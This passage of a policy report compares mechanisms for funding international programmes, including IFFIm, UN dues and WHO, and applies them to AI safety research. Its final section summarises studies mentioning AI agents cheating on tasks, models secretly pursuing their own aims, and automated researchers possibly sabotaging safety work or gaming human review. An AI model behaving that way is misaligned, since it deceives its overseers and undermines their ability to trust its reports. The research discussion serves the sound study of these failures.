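A programme that borrowed the full amount would receive nothing more from this donor for 20 years, because every payment would go to investors. If it borrowed only up to the 76.2% limit, it would keep about US$2.4 million of each year's US$10 million. A higher interest rate makes the exchange worse. At 5%, the programme would give up US$200 million in later payments for less than US$125 million now.

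Over its lifetime, IFFIm expects to pass on more than 90% of what donors pledge, compared with 62% to 74% in this example. It can do so because it has borrowed only part of the value of its pledges, mostly for much less than 20 years, and has earned income on the cash it holds.

Borrowing is worthwhile if early spending saves or achieves more than the interest costs. In 2025 IFFIm gave Gavi US$72 million to pay in advance for a malaria vaccine, and the manufacturer agreed to a price of US$2.99 a dose. Gavi's *IFFIm Chair Report* (2025) estimates that the deal will save US$90 million over five years, enough to vaccinate nearly seven million more children. Five years of interest on US$72 million at 4% would be about US$16 million. The deal looks very good if the early payment produced the whole discount, though a buyer as large as Gavi might have negotiated some of it anyway.

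### IFFIm's part in Gavi's budget for 2026 to 2030

IFFIm expects to provide US$1.34 billion of Gavi's US$10 billion spending plan, with US$566 million coming from new commitments and US$776 million from earlier pledges and a released reserve.

Gavi says six governments have promised IFFIm around US$800 million in new money, but the amounts it lists add up to about US$1.05 billion at end-2025 exchange rates. The lower total seems to leave out France's €240 million. Gavi's figure of US$566 million is smaller than either total because it includes only what IFFIm can provide after keeping a buffer against risk.

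These promises were not all binding when donors made them. In December 2025, six months after Gavi's summit, five governments were still working on their agreements, and in June 2026 Fitch described their pledges as still being finalised. IFFIm's long contracts therefore begin as ordinary replenishment pledges. The contracts also expire, and IFFIm recorded no new commitments in 2024 or 2025. Kenneth Lay, its chair until the end of 2025, told GlobalCapital that IFFIm needed more commitments to remain a key part of Gavi's funding.

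### Why more governments have not joined

Budget accounting is one of the main obstacles to such promises. Under some countries' rules, a government that promises US$100 million a year for ten years must count the whole US$1 billion in the year it signs, so its finance ministry has to fit ten years of payments into one budget. According to GlobalCapital, this is one reason the United States never joined.

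When IFFIm began, Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, let European donors count each payment in the year they made it. When Gordon Brown, the former British prime minister, later tried to set up a similar facility for education, Eurostat required donors to count the full amount when they pledged, so the facility had to adopt a different design. Donors to a fund that copied IFFIm today might not get the same favorable treatment as IFFIm's first donors.

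The legal work can also take years. Each donor makes its commitment under its own law, and IFFIm had to work closely with the Canadian authorities before Canada could join. Brazil made a political commitment in 2006, but its pledge did not take effect until 2018. Germany gives Gavi money over several years without using IFFIm, so it avoids this work and can change course more easily. In early 2026 Japan was considering whether to join IFFIm.

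A reasonable democratic objection is that a 20-year contract restricts governments that voters have not yet elected. It also protects one programme at the expense of others, since a minister who has to cut the aid budget will look first at the parts that no contract protects. IFFIm's supporters can reply that governments already bind their successors when they borrow or order warships, but those successors will still have less money for whatever they consider urgent.

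IFFIm has commissioned a review of how it could attract donors and make better use of its capacity, with decisions due in December 2026. Gavi has approved another source of flexible cash, through the European Investment Bank's Frontloading Facility (Gavi, 2026).

### Saving instead of borrowing

Front-loading suits urgent needs. A child who misses a measles vaccine this year may catch measles before the next donor payment arrives, and a vaccination campaign can prevent later costs. But work that needs roughly the same staff and equipment every year for decades would run out of money if it spent 20 years of income early.

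A long legal commitment can help long-horizon AI safety research if nobody borrows against it and the recipient spends each US$10 million payment as it arrives. The main weakness of fixed payments is that inflation erodes them. If prices rise by 3% a year, the twentieth payment buys only what US$5.5 million buys today.

A reserve is money that an organisation sets aside in good years to spend in bad ones. If a programme that costs US$100 million a year lost 20% of its income, roughly the size of the Global Fund's latest fall in pledges, a reserve of US$60 million would cover the gap for three years. If the income never recovered, the reserve would only give the programme those three years to find new donors or shrink in an orderly way.

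An endowment is a pool of capital that an organisation invests permanently, spending only the returns. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funds medical research this way. To pay out a constant amount each year indefinitely, an endowment needs capital equal to that amount divided by its real return, meaning the return after inflation and fees. At a real return of 4%, paying US$100 million a year requires US$2.5 billion.

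| Real return | Capital to pay US$100 million a year indefinitely | Capital to pay it for 20 years, then close |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | US$5.00 billion | US$1.64 billion |
| 3% | US$3.33 billion | US$1.49 billion |
| 4% | US$2.50 billion | US$1.36 billion |
| 5% | US$2.00 billion | US$1.25 billion |

The payments rise with inflation, and the first comes a year after the donors provide the capital. A very safe portfolio may not earn 4% after inflation. IFFIm's investments returned 4.73% in 2025, when US consumer prices rose by a little under 3%, so the real return was about 2%. Shares have usually earned more over long periods, but they can fall sharply. If a US$2.5 billion endowment lost a fifth of its value in its first year, it could pay only US$80 million a year at the same 4% return. Many universities reduce the effect of such losses by basing their spending on their endowment's average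 value over several years.

Gavi earns about US$137 million a year from investments, presumably mostly on money it has received but not yet spent, so this income would shrink if donors paid later or Gavi spent faster. An endowment's income would not depend on a delay between receiving money and spending it.

An endowment requires donors to provide 25 years' worth of spending at the start, and they are hard to persuade when the same US$2.5 billion could buy vaccines immediately. It also takes away their power to stop paying if the organisation performs badly. A fund that closes after 20 years reduces both problems. At a 4% return, it needs a little over half as much capital, and its managers know from the beginning that they will have to justify any further money.

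## Assessed contributions and whether members pay them

IFFIm's contracts bind only the governments that choose to sign them, whereas an organisation with assessed contributions charges every member, including those that would rather not pay. The United Nations has the best-known system of this kind. Most of its members pay what they owe, but its largest contributor has recently paid little more than half.

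### From a budget to a national bill

Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves a budget and divides the cost among the 193 member states. The regular budget for 2026 is US$3,450,426,300, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Members receive separate bills for peacekeeping and for international tribunals, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* web page.

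The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) fixes each member's share of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027. The calculation has four main steps:

1. Average each country's gross national income over three and six years, and convert it to dollars.
2. Subtract an allowance for debt.
3. Reduce the result for any country whose income per person is below the world average.
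4. Apply a minimum share of 0.001%, a maximum of 0.01% for the least developed countries and a maximum of 22% for everyone else.

Other members make up what these reductions and limits remove. The third step uses this formula:

*income counted = Y × [1 − 0.8 × (1 − y ÷ w)]*

Here *Y* is the country's national income after the debt allowance, *y* is that income per person, and *w* is the world average income per person. A country at half the world average has 60% of its income counted.

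India's income per person was roughly a fifth of the world average in the years used for the current scale, so the formula counts about 36% of its income. India earns a little over 3% of the world's income, and 36% of that is about 1.1%, which matches its official share of 1.106%.

India's share of the UN's 2026 budget is US$38.2 million. India paid its bill in full in February, at US$35.18 million, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). The bill was about 8% lower than India's share, probably because the UN subtracts other income and credits before it charges members.

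The table applies the scale to the whole 2026 budget, so actual bills may be somewhat lower.

| Member | Share | Share of 2026 budget (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | 759.1 |
| China | 20.004% | 690.2 |
| Japan | 6.930% | 239.1 |
| Germany | 5.692% | 196.4 |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | 137.7 |
| France | 3.858% | 133.1 |
| India | 1.106% | 38.2 |
| Nigeria | 0.150% | 5.2 |
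| Bangladesh | 0.010% | 0.35 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001% | 0.03 |

The seven largest contributors owe 65% of the UN's regular budget. The Global Fund's seven largest donors provided 82% of its money.

### Losing the vote

UN members have 30 days to pay their assessed contributions. Payment is a treaty obligation, but the UN can't seize a government's assets to collect it. Its main sanction, under Article 19 of the Charter, is to take away a member's vote in the General Assembly once the member's arrears equal or exceed the contributions due for the previous two full years. The Assembly can make an exception if the failure to pay was beyond the member's control.

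A member can therefore owe nearly two years of dues indefinitely without losing its vote, as long as it pays enough to keep the debt from growing. The sanction is even weaker for a permanent member of the Security Council, which keeps its veto.

The UN has applied Article 19 mostly to smaller contributors. Iran lost its vote in 2021 and again in January 2022, when US sanctions made it hard to transfer money. It recovered its vote both times after Iranian funds frozen in South Korea went towards the debt. The Assembly has repeatedly let Somalia, the Comoros, and São Tomé and Príncipe vote despite their arrears.

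Large members have been treated more leniently. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for UN peacekeeping operations that they considered unlawful. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the costs were expenses of the organisation, and by 1964 the Soviet Union had passed the two-year limit on arrears, beyond which a member can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly avoided a confrontation by holding almost its entire session that year without a formal vote. In 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the sanction and reserved the right to withhold money itself.

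The United States came close to losing its vote in the late 1990s. Congress then passed the Helms-Biden legislation, which tied payment of the arrears to UN reforms (Congressional Research Service, *The United States and United Nations Reform*, 2026). The threat of losing its vote may have helped persuade the United States to pay, but the country also secured a permanent discount when the Assembly lowered the maximum share from 25% to 22%.

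The United States is again close to the limit of two years' dues, which would be roughly US$4.4 billion based on its 2026 bills of about US$2.2 billion. It owed US$4.26 billion at the end of September 2026, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Without the US$827 million it had paid a few weeks earlier, it would have owed nearly US$5.1 billion and probably passed the limit. The UN makes its own calculation, and new bills or payments before January could change the result.

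### How one member's arrears caused a cash shortage

Unpaid contributions to the regular budget totaled US$1.46 billion at the end of September 2026, of which the United States owed US$1.31 billion. By then 141 members had paid in full, up from 136 a year earlier.

The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026). It paid about US$160 million in February 2026. In April, according to a Devex report cited by the Congressional Research Service, the administration circulated a document offering to pay a "significant" portion of what the US owed if the UN made reforms, including changing staff pensions and cutting senior posts. The US paid US$725 million towards the regular budget in September.

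Peacekeeping is worse off. Business Standard reports that members owed US$4.1 billion and that two of them owed about 88% of it. The United States owed US$2.95 billion, part of which reflects a legal dispute dating from 1994, when Congress capped US payments at 25% of peacekeeping costs. The UN charges the country 26.15%, so its debt would grow even if it paid every bill up to the cap.

The UN can cover short delays in members' payments from its reserves. By October 2025 it had borrowed all the money in its Working Capital Fund and expected to start on another reserve that month, which would leave only surplus cash from closed war crimes tribunals (United Nations, 2025). Early in 2026 the Secretary-General warned that the UN could run out of cash by July (United Nations, *Amid Record UN Cash-Flow Challenges, Budget Committee Begins Resumed Session*, 2026).

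A UN rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to return any unspent part of its budget as credits against members' future bills, even if the money had gone unspent only because members hadn't paid it. Suppose the UN approves a budget of US$100 million but receives and spends only US$80 million. It credits the other US$20 million to members and later bills them for US$80 million instead of US$100 million. If a fifth of that also goes unpaid, it collects US$64 million.

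Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) reports that the Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026. For a four-year trial period, the UN will return unspent funds only when it has the cash to back them (Onmanorama, 2026). The change should stop refunds from deepening the cash shortage, but it doesn't make members pay. Before the vote, China's representative called the largest contributor's arrears the root cause of the shortage.

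China paid US$641.4 million towards the regular budget in September. So the two members that owe 42% of the budget made large payments about nine months into the year, while 55 members had paid in full within the 30 days allowed. An organisation that pays salaries every month can run short of cash even if every member pays by December.

The UN has also cut its spending. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2026 regular budget 15% below the 2025 one, but IISD's dollar amounts show a fall of US$270 million, or about 7%. The 15% figure matches a cut the Secretary-General had proposed. The 2026 budget abolishes an estimated 2,900 posts.

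### Collection rates and pledge conversion

No published collection rate for dues is exactly comparable to the Global Fund's pledge conversion rate. The Global Fund can trace payments to a three-year round of pledges, while the UN's total for unpaid dues combines the current year's bills with older debts.

The UN's regular budgets for 2025 and 2026 total about US$7.2 billion. Judging by India's bill, the UN charged members perhaps US$6.6 billion of that. If all US$1.46 billion of the unpaid money dates from those two years, members had paid roughly 78% of their bills for the period by the end of September 2026. If some of the debt is older, they had paid a larger share.

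| What governments owed or promised | Share paid |
|---|---|
| Global Fund's Seventh Replenishment, announced pledges | 75% |
| Global Fund's Seventh Replenishment, adjusted pledges | 86% |
| Global Fund's Seventh Replenishment, signed agreements | 97% |
| UN regular budget, 2025 and 2026, all members | at least 78% |
| UN regular budget, 2025 and 2026, all members except the United States | at least 97% |

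The Global Fund's figures were taken at the end of its three-year period and include private donors, while the UN's were taken with three months left in a two-year period. A UN bill is most like a signed Global Fund agreement, because both create a legal debt. Compared with signed agreements, the UN did much worse overall, but its other 192 members paid about as reliably as the Global Fund's donors did after signing.

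The United States paid about US$885 million towards the regular budget in 2025 and 2026, or 56% of its share of the two budgets. Some of that money may have gone towards older debts. It paid the Global Fund 52% of its announced pledge for 2023 to 2025, and 63% of the amount that other donors' pledges had unlocked. A treaty obligation seems to have made little difference to how much it paid. The same administration was responsible for most of both shortfalls, so this may reflect one government's behaviour more than the effect of compulsory dues in general.

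### WHO's move towards dues

The World Health Organization (WHO) has been trying to reduce its dependence on voluntary contributions. In 2022–2023, assessed contributions covered less than a fifth of its budget. Most of the rest was voluntary, and donors had earmarked much of it for particular diseases or projects, so WHO could have plenty of money for polio while struggling to pay for its emergency staff or basic health data.

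WHO's members approved dues of about US$929 million for 2008–2009 and US$957 million for 2022–2023, an increase of 3% over fourteen years in which prices rose by much more. Voluntary donors, who could choose what they paid for, provided nearly all the growth in WHO's budget.

In May 2022 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members have a vote, agreed to work towards raising members' dues to half of the 2022–2023 core budget by 2030–2031, or more than US$2 billion per two-year budget. Because the target is based on a past budget, WHO can't get closer to it by cutting its current budget.

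The Assembly raised dues by 20% in 2023 and by another 20% in 2025. On paper this took them from US$957 million to US$1.38 billion:

*957 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1,378*

Reaching the goal would require a further increase of at least 50%. Even so, more than 190 governments agreed to pay 44% more over two budgets, while many were cutting aid. Finance ministries had resisted higher dues for decades, so the agreement is fairly good evidence that members will accept them if the organisation argues for them and phases them in.

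The American withdrawal from WHO undid much of the gain from higher assessed contributions. The American share, 22% of US$1.38 billion, would have been about US$303 million, more than the US$230 million that the second increase was meant to raise. President Trump announced the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid its dues for the current financial year.

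The United States left WHO without paying the roughly US$260 million it owed for 2024 and 2025, and the US government denied that it had to settle the debt first. WHO's constitution lets the World Health Assembly suspend the vote of a member that doesn't pay, but losing the vote doesn't matter to a country that is leaving.

WHO lost even more in voluntary contributions. In 2022–2023 the United States gave roughly five times as much voluntarily as it paid in dues. In 2025 WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–2027 from US$5.3 billion to US$4.2 billion.

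WHO still needs voluntary money, and in 2024 it sought more through an "investment round" much like a replenishment. It estimated that its core work from 2025 to 2028 would cost US$11.1 billion. Dues would cover US$4 billion, and WHO asked donors for the remaining US$7.1 billion. New pledges had reached about US$1.7 billion by the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro that November. WHO counted US$3.8 billion, or 53% of the target, by including money it had already secured or expected.

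The Global Fund raised 70% of its target a year later, but the comparison is a little unfair to WHO, which was holding its first such round and asking for flexible money from donors used to choosing their own projects. The result still suggests that WHO can't easily replace the rest of its earmarked funding through a pledging campaign alone. Higher dues gave it a smaller sum it could use freely, and most members still have to pay them.

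### The Multilateral Fund's fixed shares

The Multilateral Fund combines replenishment with a compulsory formula. It was set up under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, and helps developing countries stop using chemicals that damage the layer or warm the climate. Every three years the treaty's members negotiate a new total, drawing on an expert panel's estimate of what countries will need. Industrialised countries then divide the contributions according to the UN scale. China and other developing countries don't have to contribute, so most contributors owe a larger share than they do at the UN.

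The total for 2024 to 2026 is US$965 million, the largest in the Fund's history. The earlier totals were US$450 million for 2012 to 2014, US$507.5 million for 2015 to 2017, and US$540 million for each of the next two periods. These totals include some money carried over from earlier periods. Their volatility is about 24%, measured the same way as the Global Fund's 21%, but nearly all of it comes from the latest increase of 79%. That increase followed an amendment to the treaty that added hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, to the chemicals that countries must reduce.

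Since 1991 industrialised countries have paid well over 90% of the contributions they agreed to. Russia and other former Soviet states, whose economies were collapsing, owed much of the early debt. The Fund doesn't rely on a rule like Article 19 that automatically takes away a late payer's vote. It lets many contributors pay in their own currency at an exchange rate fixed in advance, which reduces the risk that a government will owe more than it budgeted for.

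A formula for shares mainly prevents one government from quietly cutting its own contribution. France reduced its pledge to the Global Fund by 59% without persuading anyone else. In the Multilateral Fund, France would have to argue for a smaller total for everyone or openly refuse to pay its agreed share. But the total is still a political choice that members make every three years, and they could agree to halve it.

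The Multilateral Fund also has advantages that few other funds share. Its contributors signed a treaty with measurable targets, cheap substitutes existed for many of the chemicals, and the sums are small. US$965 million over three years is less than a tenth of what the Global Fund can allocate to countries. These conditions may explain the fund's good payment record as much as the assessment scale does.

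### Inspections and assistance at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, funds some of its work from assessed contributions and the rest from voluntary ones. The assessed contributions are based on the UN scale and fund the regular budget, which was a little over €400 million a year in the mid-2020s. This budget pays for most of the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

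The IAEA's help for developing countries, such as cancer treatment and crop research, depends mainly on the voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund. Members set the fund's target, recently around €95 million a year, and the IAEA tells each member what its share would be under the scale. No member is obliged to pay that share, but in recent years the fund has usually received around 90% of its target or more. Publishing each member's fair share seems to work quite well even without a legal duty, though the target is modest and members agree it in advance.

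Developing countries have long complained about the division. They want money for technical cooperation to be "sufficient, assured and predictable", as money for inspections is supposed to be. The IAEA's work to protect nuclear material from theft also relies heavily on voluntary contributions, many of them restricted to particular uses.

Funding inspections through dues is meant to prevent a government under inspection from reducing the number of visits by withdrawing a donation, or a donor from buying more visits to its rivals. Funders might also try to influence safety rules and audits this way, because they may not like the results.

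### The arguments for and against dues

Assessed contributions, or dues, bring in money from governments that would otherwise give little. In 2024 China paid US$2.2 billion in dues across the UN system but gave only US$265 million voluntarily, according to Schaefer's testimony to a congressional committee, *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations* (2026). Dues made up about 89% of its total. The United States paid US$3.2 billion in dues and gave US$11 billion voluntarily. It provided more than half of government funding for each of the UN's refugee, migration and food agencies, so all three were highly exposed when it began to cut its funding.

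Dues can also support work that powerful governments dislike. The UN human rights office gets about 40% of its money from the regular budget, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). A government angered by the office's findings can stop donating, but it still owes its share of that 40%. Members can still cut the regular budget, however. In December 2025 more than 40 countries complained that the UN's latest cuts had fallen disproportionately on human rights.

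Critics object that compulsory dues tend to freeze budgets. With fixed shares, a government can lower its own bill only by lowering the total:

*cut in the total budget = saving ÷ the government's share*

To save US$10 million a year on the UN's regular budget, Germany would have to persuade the Assembly to cut the whole budget by US$176 million. Large contributors therefore have a strong reason to oppose any growth, which is consistent with WHO's dues staying nearly flat for fourteen years. Voluntary funds can grow whenever a few donors are willing to pay, which is partly why nearly three quarters of the UN's funding is now voluntary.

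Schaefer, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington, is more concerned about accountability. The smallest contributors each pay US$34,504 a year towards the regular budget and have the same vote in the Assembly as the United States. On the current scale, the 129 members with the smallest shares pay less than 2% of that budget in total. They make up two thirds of the membership, enough under the Charter to pass a budget even if every member votes. In practice the Assembly usually settles the budget by consensus, which gives the large contributors more influence than their votes alone would.

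Schaefer argues that withholding money has been the most effective way to impose reform. His main example, Helms-Biden, did lead to lower American dues and some changes in management. But if members make an organisation perform by withholding money, it can rely on dues only while no large member is dissatisfied. Schaefer also calls complete non-payment "very disruptive" and says that the administration's delays have weakened its attempt to gain influence. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress believe that the United States would be more likely to win reforms if it paid on time.

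Withholding also hurts the members that do pay. When the United States stopped paying, the UN had to cut services that other members had already paid for. A donor to the Global Fund can openly reduce its next pledge, and the Fund can plan for less, whereas the UN still budgets as if the money will come.

A new organisation would also need a treaty before it could charge dues. Governments would have to negotiate the text, and many would need their parliaments to ratify it, which usually takes years. The governments most likely to join would be those already willing to pay. A treaty can also let members leave, so even compulsory dues depend on large members thinking the work is worth the cost. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw from 31 UN entities and 35 other organisations. But it had asked Congress for money for the IAEA, which Schaefer takes as a sign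 that it still supported the agency.

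## What long-horizon AI safety research needs from its funding

Gavi and the Global Fund mostly pay for goods and services that countries need every year, so a shortfall means fewer vaccines or drugs. Depending on the kind of work, a shortfall in research funding can also end a project before it produces anything and scatter the people who knew how to do it.

### Five kinds of work

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. *Our priority research areas*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out two basic questions: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Theorists working on these questions need little equipment, but nobody can predict when they will get a result. The institute leads the Alignment Project, an international grant programme that funds both this theoretical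 work and experiments.

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. Chris Olah and his colleagues published work on this at Google in 2017, continued at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. In 2024, they found that one of Anthropic's commercial models contained millions of internal patterns corresponding to concepts. The research continued through two changes of employer, probably because the researchers moved with it.

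Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves. Each test may take only weeks, but developers keep releasing new models, so the work is continuous. AISI also runs evaluations, and in 2024 it and its American counterpart tested a version of Anthropic's Claude before release. If evaluators lose their funding for six months, they can't test the models released in that time before the public gets them.

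Shared computing lets academics run experiments that their universities couldn't afford. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the trade publication DIGIT. A government can also build its own machines, as Britain did with Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol. Credits are easy to buy at short notice, but a supercomputer takes years to plan and is out of date a few years after it opens.

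Training AI safety researchers takes from a few months to five years. Anthropic's Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for several months, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has offered PhD fellowships lasting up to five years.

The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Type of work | Funding it needs | Cost of a one-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and basic alignment | Ten years or more | Researchers take other jobs and the work stops |
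| Interpretability | Five to ten years | The team breaks up and its tools fall behind new models |
| Evaluations | Permanent | Developers release models that no outsider has tested |
| Shared computing | Three to five years per generation of hardware | Experiments wait, but little knowledge is lost |
| Training | Months for a fellowship, four or five years for a PhD | Students leave, and the field is short of researchers later |

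### Who pays now

The Alignment Project had £15 million to distribute in August 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). By February 2026 it had over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages about £450,000 per project.

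The grants are short. AISI recommended 6 to 24 months for projects in general and only 4 to 6 months for those it funds directly. It normally pays monthly in arrears, so a university has to cover the costs first. The grants can pay a PhD student, but AISI doesn't intend them to cover a full four-year PhD. They also exclude training and equipment mainly for use after the project ends. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

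The funders' plans changed quickly too. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A team that started a six-month project in February would have finished in about August, with no new round to apply to.

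AISI's other grants are smaller. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 from its Challenge Fund, and its *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks. AISI put its annual budget at £66 million in 2025, so it spends far more on its own staff and operations than on outside researchers.

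Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is probably the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. In early 2025 it invited applications for about US$40 million in technical safety grants. Schmidt Sciences gave US$10 million to 27 projects that year. Philanthropists can decide faster than governments, but their funding can also end more suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did its Future Fund, which had promised money to many AI safety researchers. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

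AI companies employ many of the field's researchers, but they don't publish comparable figures for what they spend on safety. Their commitments can be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would spend four years working out how to control AI systems more capable than people, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

Very little of this money is pooled between countries. When it launched the Alignment Project, the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute grants, computing or venture capital. Canadian and Australian public bodies joined, along with Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. But some partners pay for projects in their own countries. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that a Canadian research programme is paying for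 Amii researchers' two winning projects.

The Alignment Project therefore seems to be partly a pooled fund and partly a shared process for choosing projects. Even if donors had pooled all £27 million, the fund would be about US$36 million, or 0.3% of what donors pledged to the Global Fund's Eighth Replenishment.

### Long awards and short grants

The best evidence on funding length comes from American biology. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity, usually appoints scientists for five years and renews most appointments at least once. It funds "people, not projects", so scientists can change direction. If it ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years while the scientist looks for other funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, typically gives three- to five-year grants for specified projects.

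*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended more on NIH grants. After removing people without a close match, the study had 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. It gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI group, then compared how each group's output changed.

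An HHMI appointment increased a scientist's publications by about 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1% of papers. HHMI scientists also published about 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower than anything they had published before the appointment, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

For three years after the appointments, the two groups performed about equally well. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that judged them by their papers at the end of a three-year replenishment cycle would have seen no benefit.

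The study can't show how much of the improvement came from longer funding, because HHMI also gave its scientists more money, more freedom and better feedback. They published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. HHMI also picks exceptional people, and may have spotted promise that the study couldn't measure.

For AI safety, the result probably applies best to theory and ambitious interpretability work, where a team may fail for years before it succeeds. It is much less relevant to evaluations, which have to produce results within weeks. AI researchers also publish faster than biologists, so a funder might learn more from a three-year review of their work.

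### Gaps between grants

A programme can have long-term support and still lose people because a payment is late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied NIH grants that were renewed, so every lab in the study eventually got its money. More than 20% of these renewals between 2005 and 2018 came with a gap of over 30 days. The study used tax and employment records to compare staff in those labs with staff in labs that had no gap.

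In labs with only one major NIH grant, a funding gap made staff 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to no longer be working in the United States. About half of these people seem to have left the country. The increase was largest for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, at 6.1 points, while the study found no effect on faculty jobs. Among people who kept working in the United States, those who had been through a gap earned 20% less than their peers.

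Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, so much of the damage seems to happen early. One lab head told the researchers that a technician had taken another job by the time the money arrived.

Labs with several major NIH grants showed no effect from late payments, which suggests that a second source of money can protect a team.

The fall in earnings may not apply to AI safety. Many researchers in the field could earn more at an AI company, so a funding gap might even raise their pay. The option of a better-paid job also makes it easier for them to leave. Some would continue useful work on company safety teams, but a public programme that needs independent evaluators would still lose them.

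### Growing too fast

*What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) describes what happened when Congress raised the NIH budget from about US$14 billion in 1998 to US$27 billion in 2003. Labs hired many more postdoctoral researchers, but the number of scientists running labs barely changed. Then growth stopped, and by 2007 NIH spending was 6.6% lower in real terms than in 2004. The success rate for researchers seeking their first major grant fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. Young scientists who had entered the field during the boom had to compete for fewer grants.

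Freeman and Van Reenen argue that the cost of adjusting grows faster than the size of the change, because opening five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. A common way to model this is:

*adjustment cost = k × (increase in one year)²*

Here *k* is a constant. Suppose a field is to grow from 1,000 researchers to 2,000. Adding all 1,000 in one year costs *k* × 1,000,000, while adding 200 a year for five years costs *k* × 200,000, a fifth as much.

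The slow plan also makes hiring steadier. If 10% of researchers leave each year, the fast plan needs 1,100 recruits in its first year and only 200 in the next. The slow plan needs 300 to 380 a year and then 200, so many fewer people train for jobs that won't exist.

Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output, though they couldn't rule it out. The warning is relevant to AI safety, where a few large gifts could double a small field's income in a year. But they studied medical research, where waiting five years to expand was probably acceptable. If dangerous AI systems could arrive within those five years, rapid and wasteful growth might still be better. The field can also spend extra money faster on computing and evaluations than on PhD programmes.

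### The case against ten-year programmes

AI changes so quickly that a research plan written in 2026 may be useless well before 2036. A funder that has committed for ten years may have to keep paying for work that new models have made irrelevant, while one that reviews its programmes every three years can stop.

AI systems have also begun to do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, including deception, leaking private information and telling users what they want to hear. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading earlier research, proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and building on one another's results.

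The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to design a method, and together they covered seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

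Each agent cost about US$4 an hour to run, not counting the cost of training the small models. At that rate, five agents working for 48 hours would cost US$960. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of US$150 an hour would cost US$1,200.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score is also inflated because it was the best of about 150 attempts. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs in which they detected cheating. Even so, a ten-year grant to hand-design fixes for problems like these now looks like a poor investment.

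The experiment worked because good tests for these problems already existed. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue that the most important safety questions have no such test. Before deploying a model, its developer needs to know how likely the model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims. The developer can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence and decide how much it proves.

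Combining that evidence is also hard. Suppose each of three tests would miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time, but if they share a flaw, all three could miss it 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make such mistakes harder to find, because agents built from the same model may share blind spots and because training rewards them for work that looks right to human reviewers. They worry about this even if the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the research.

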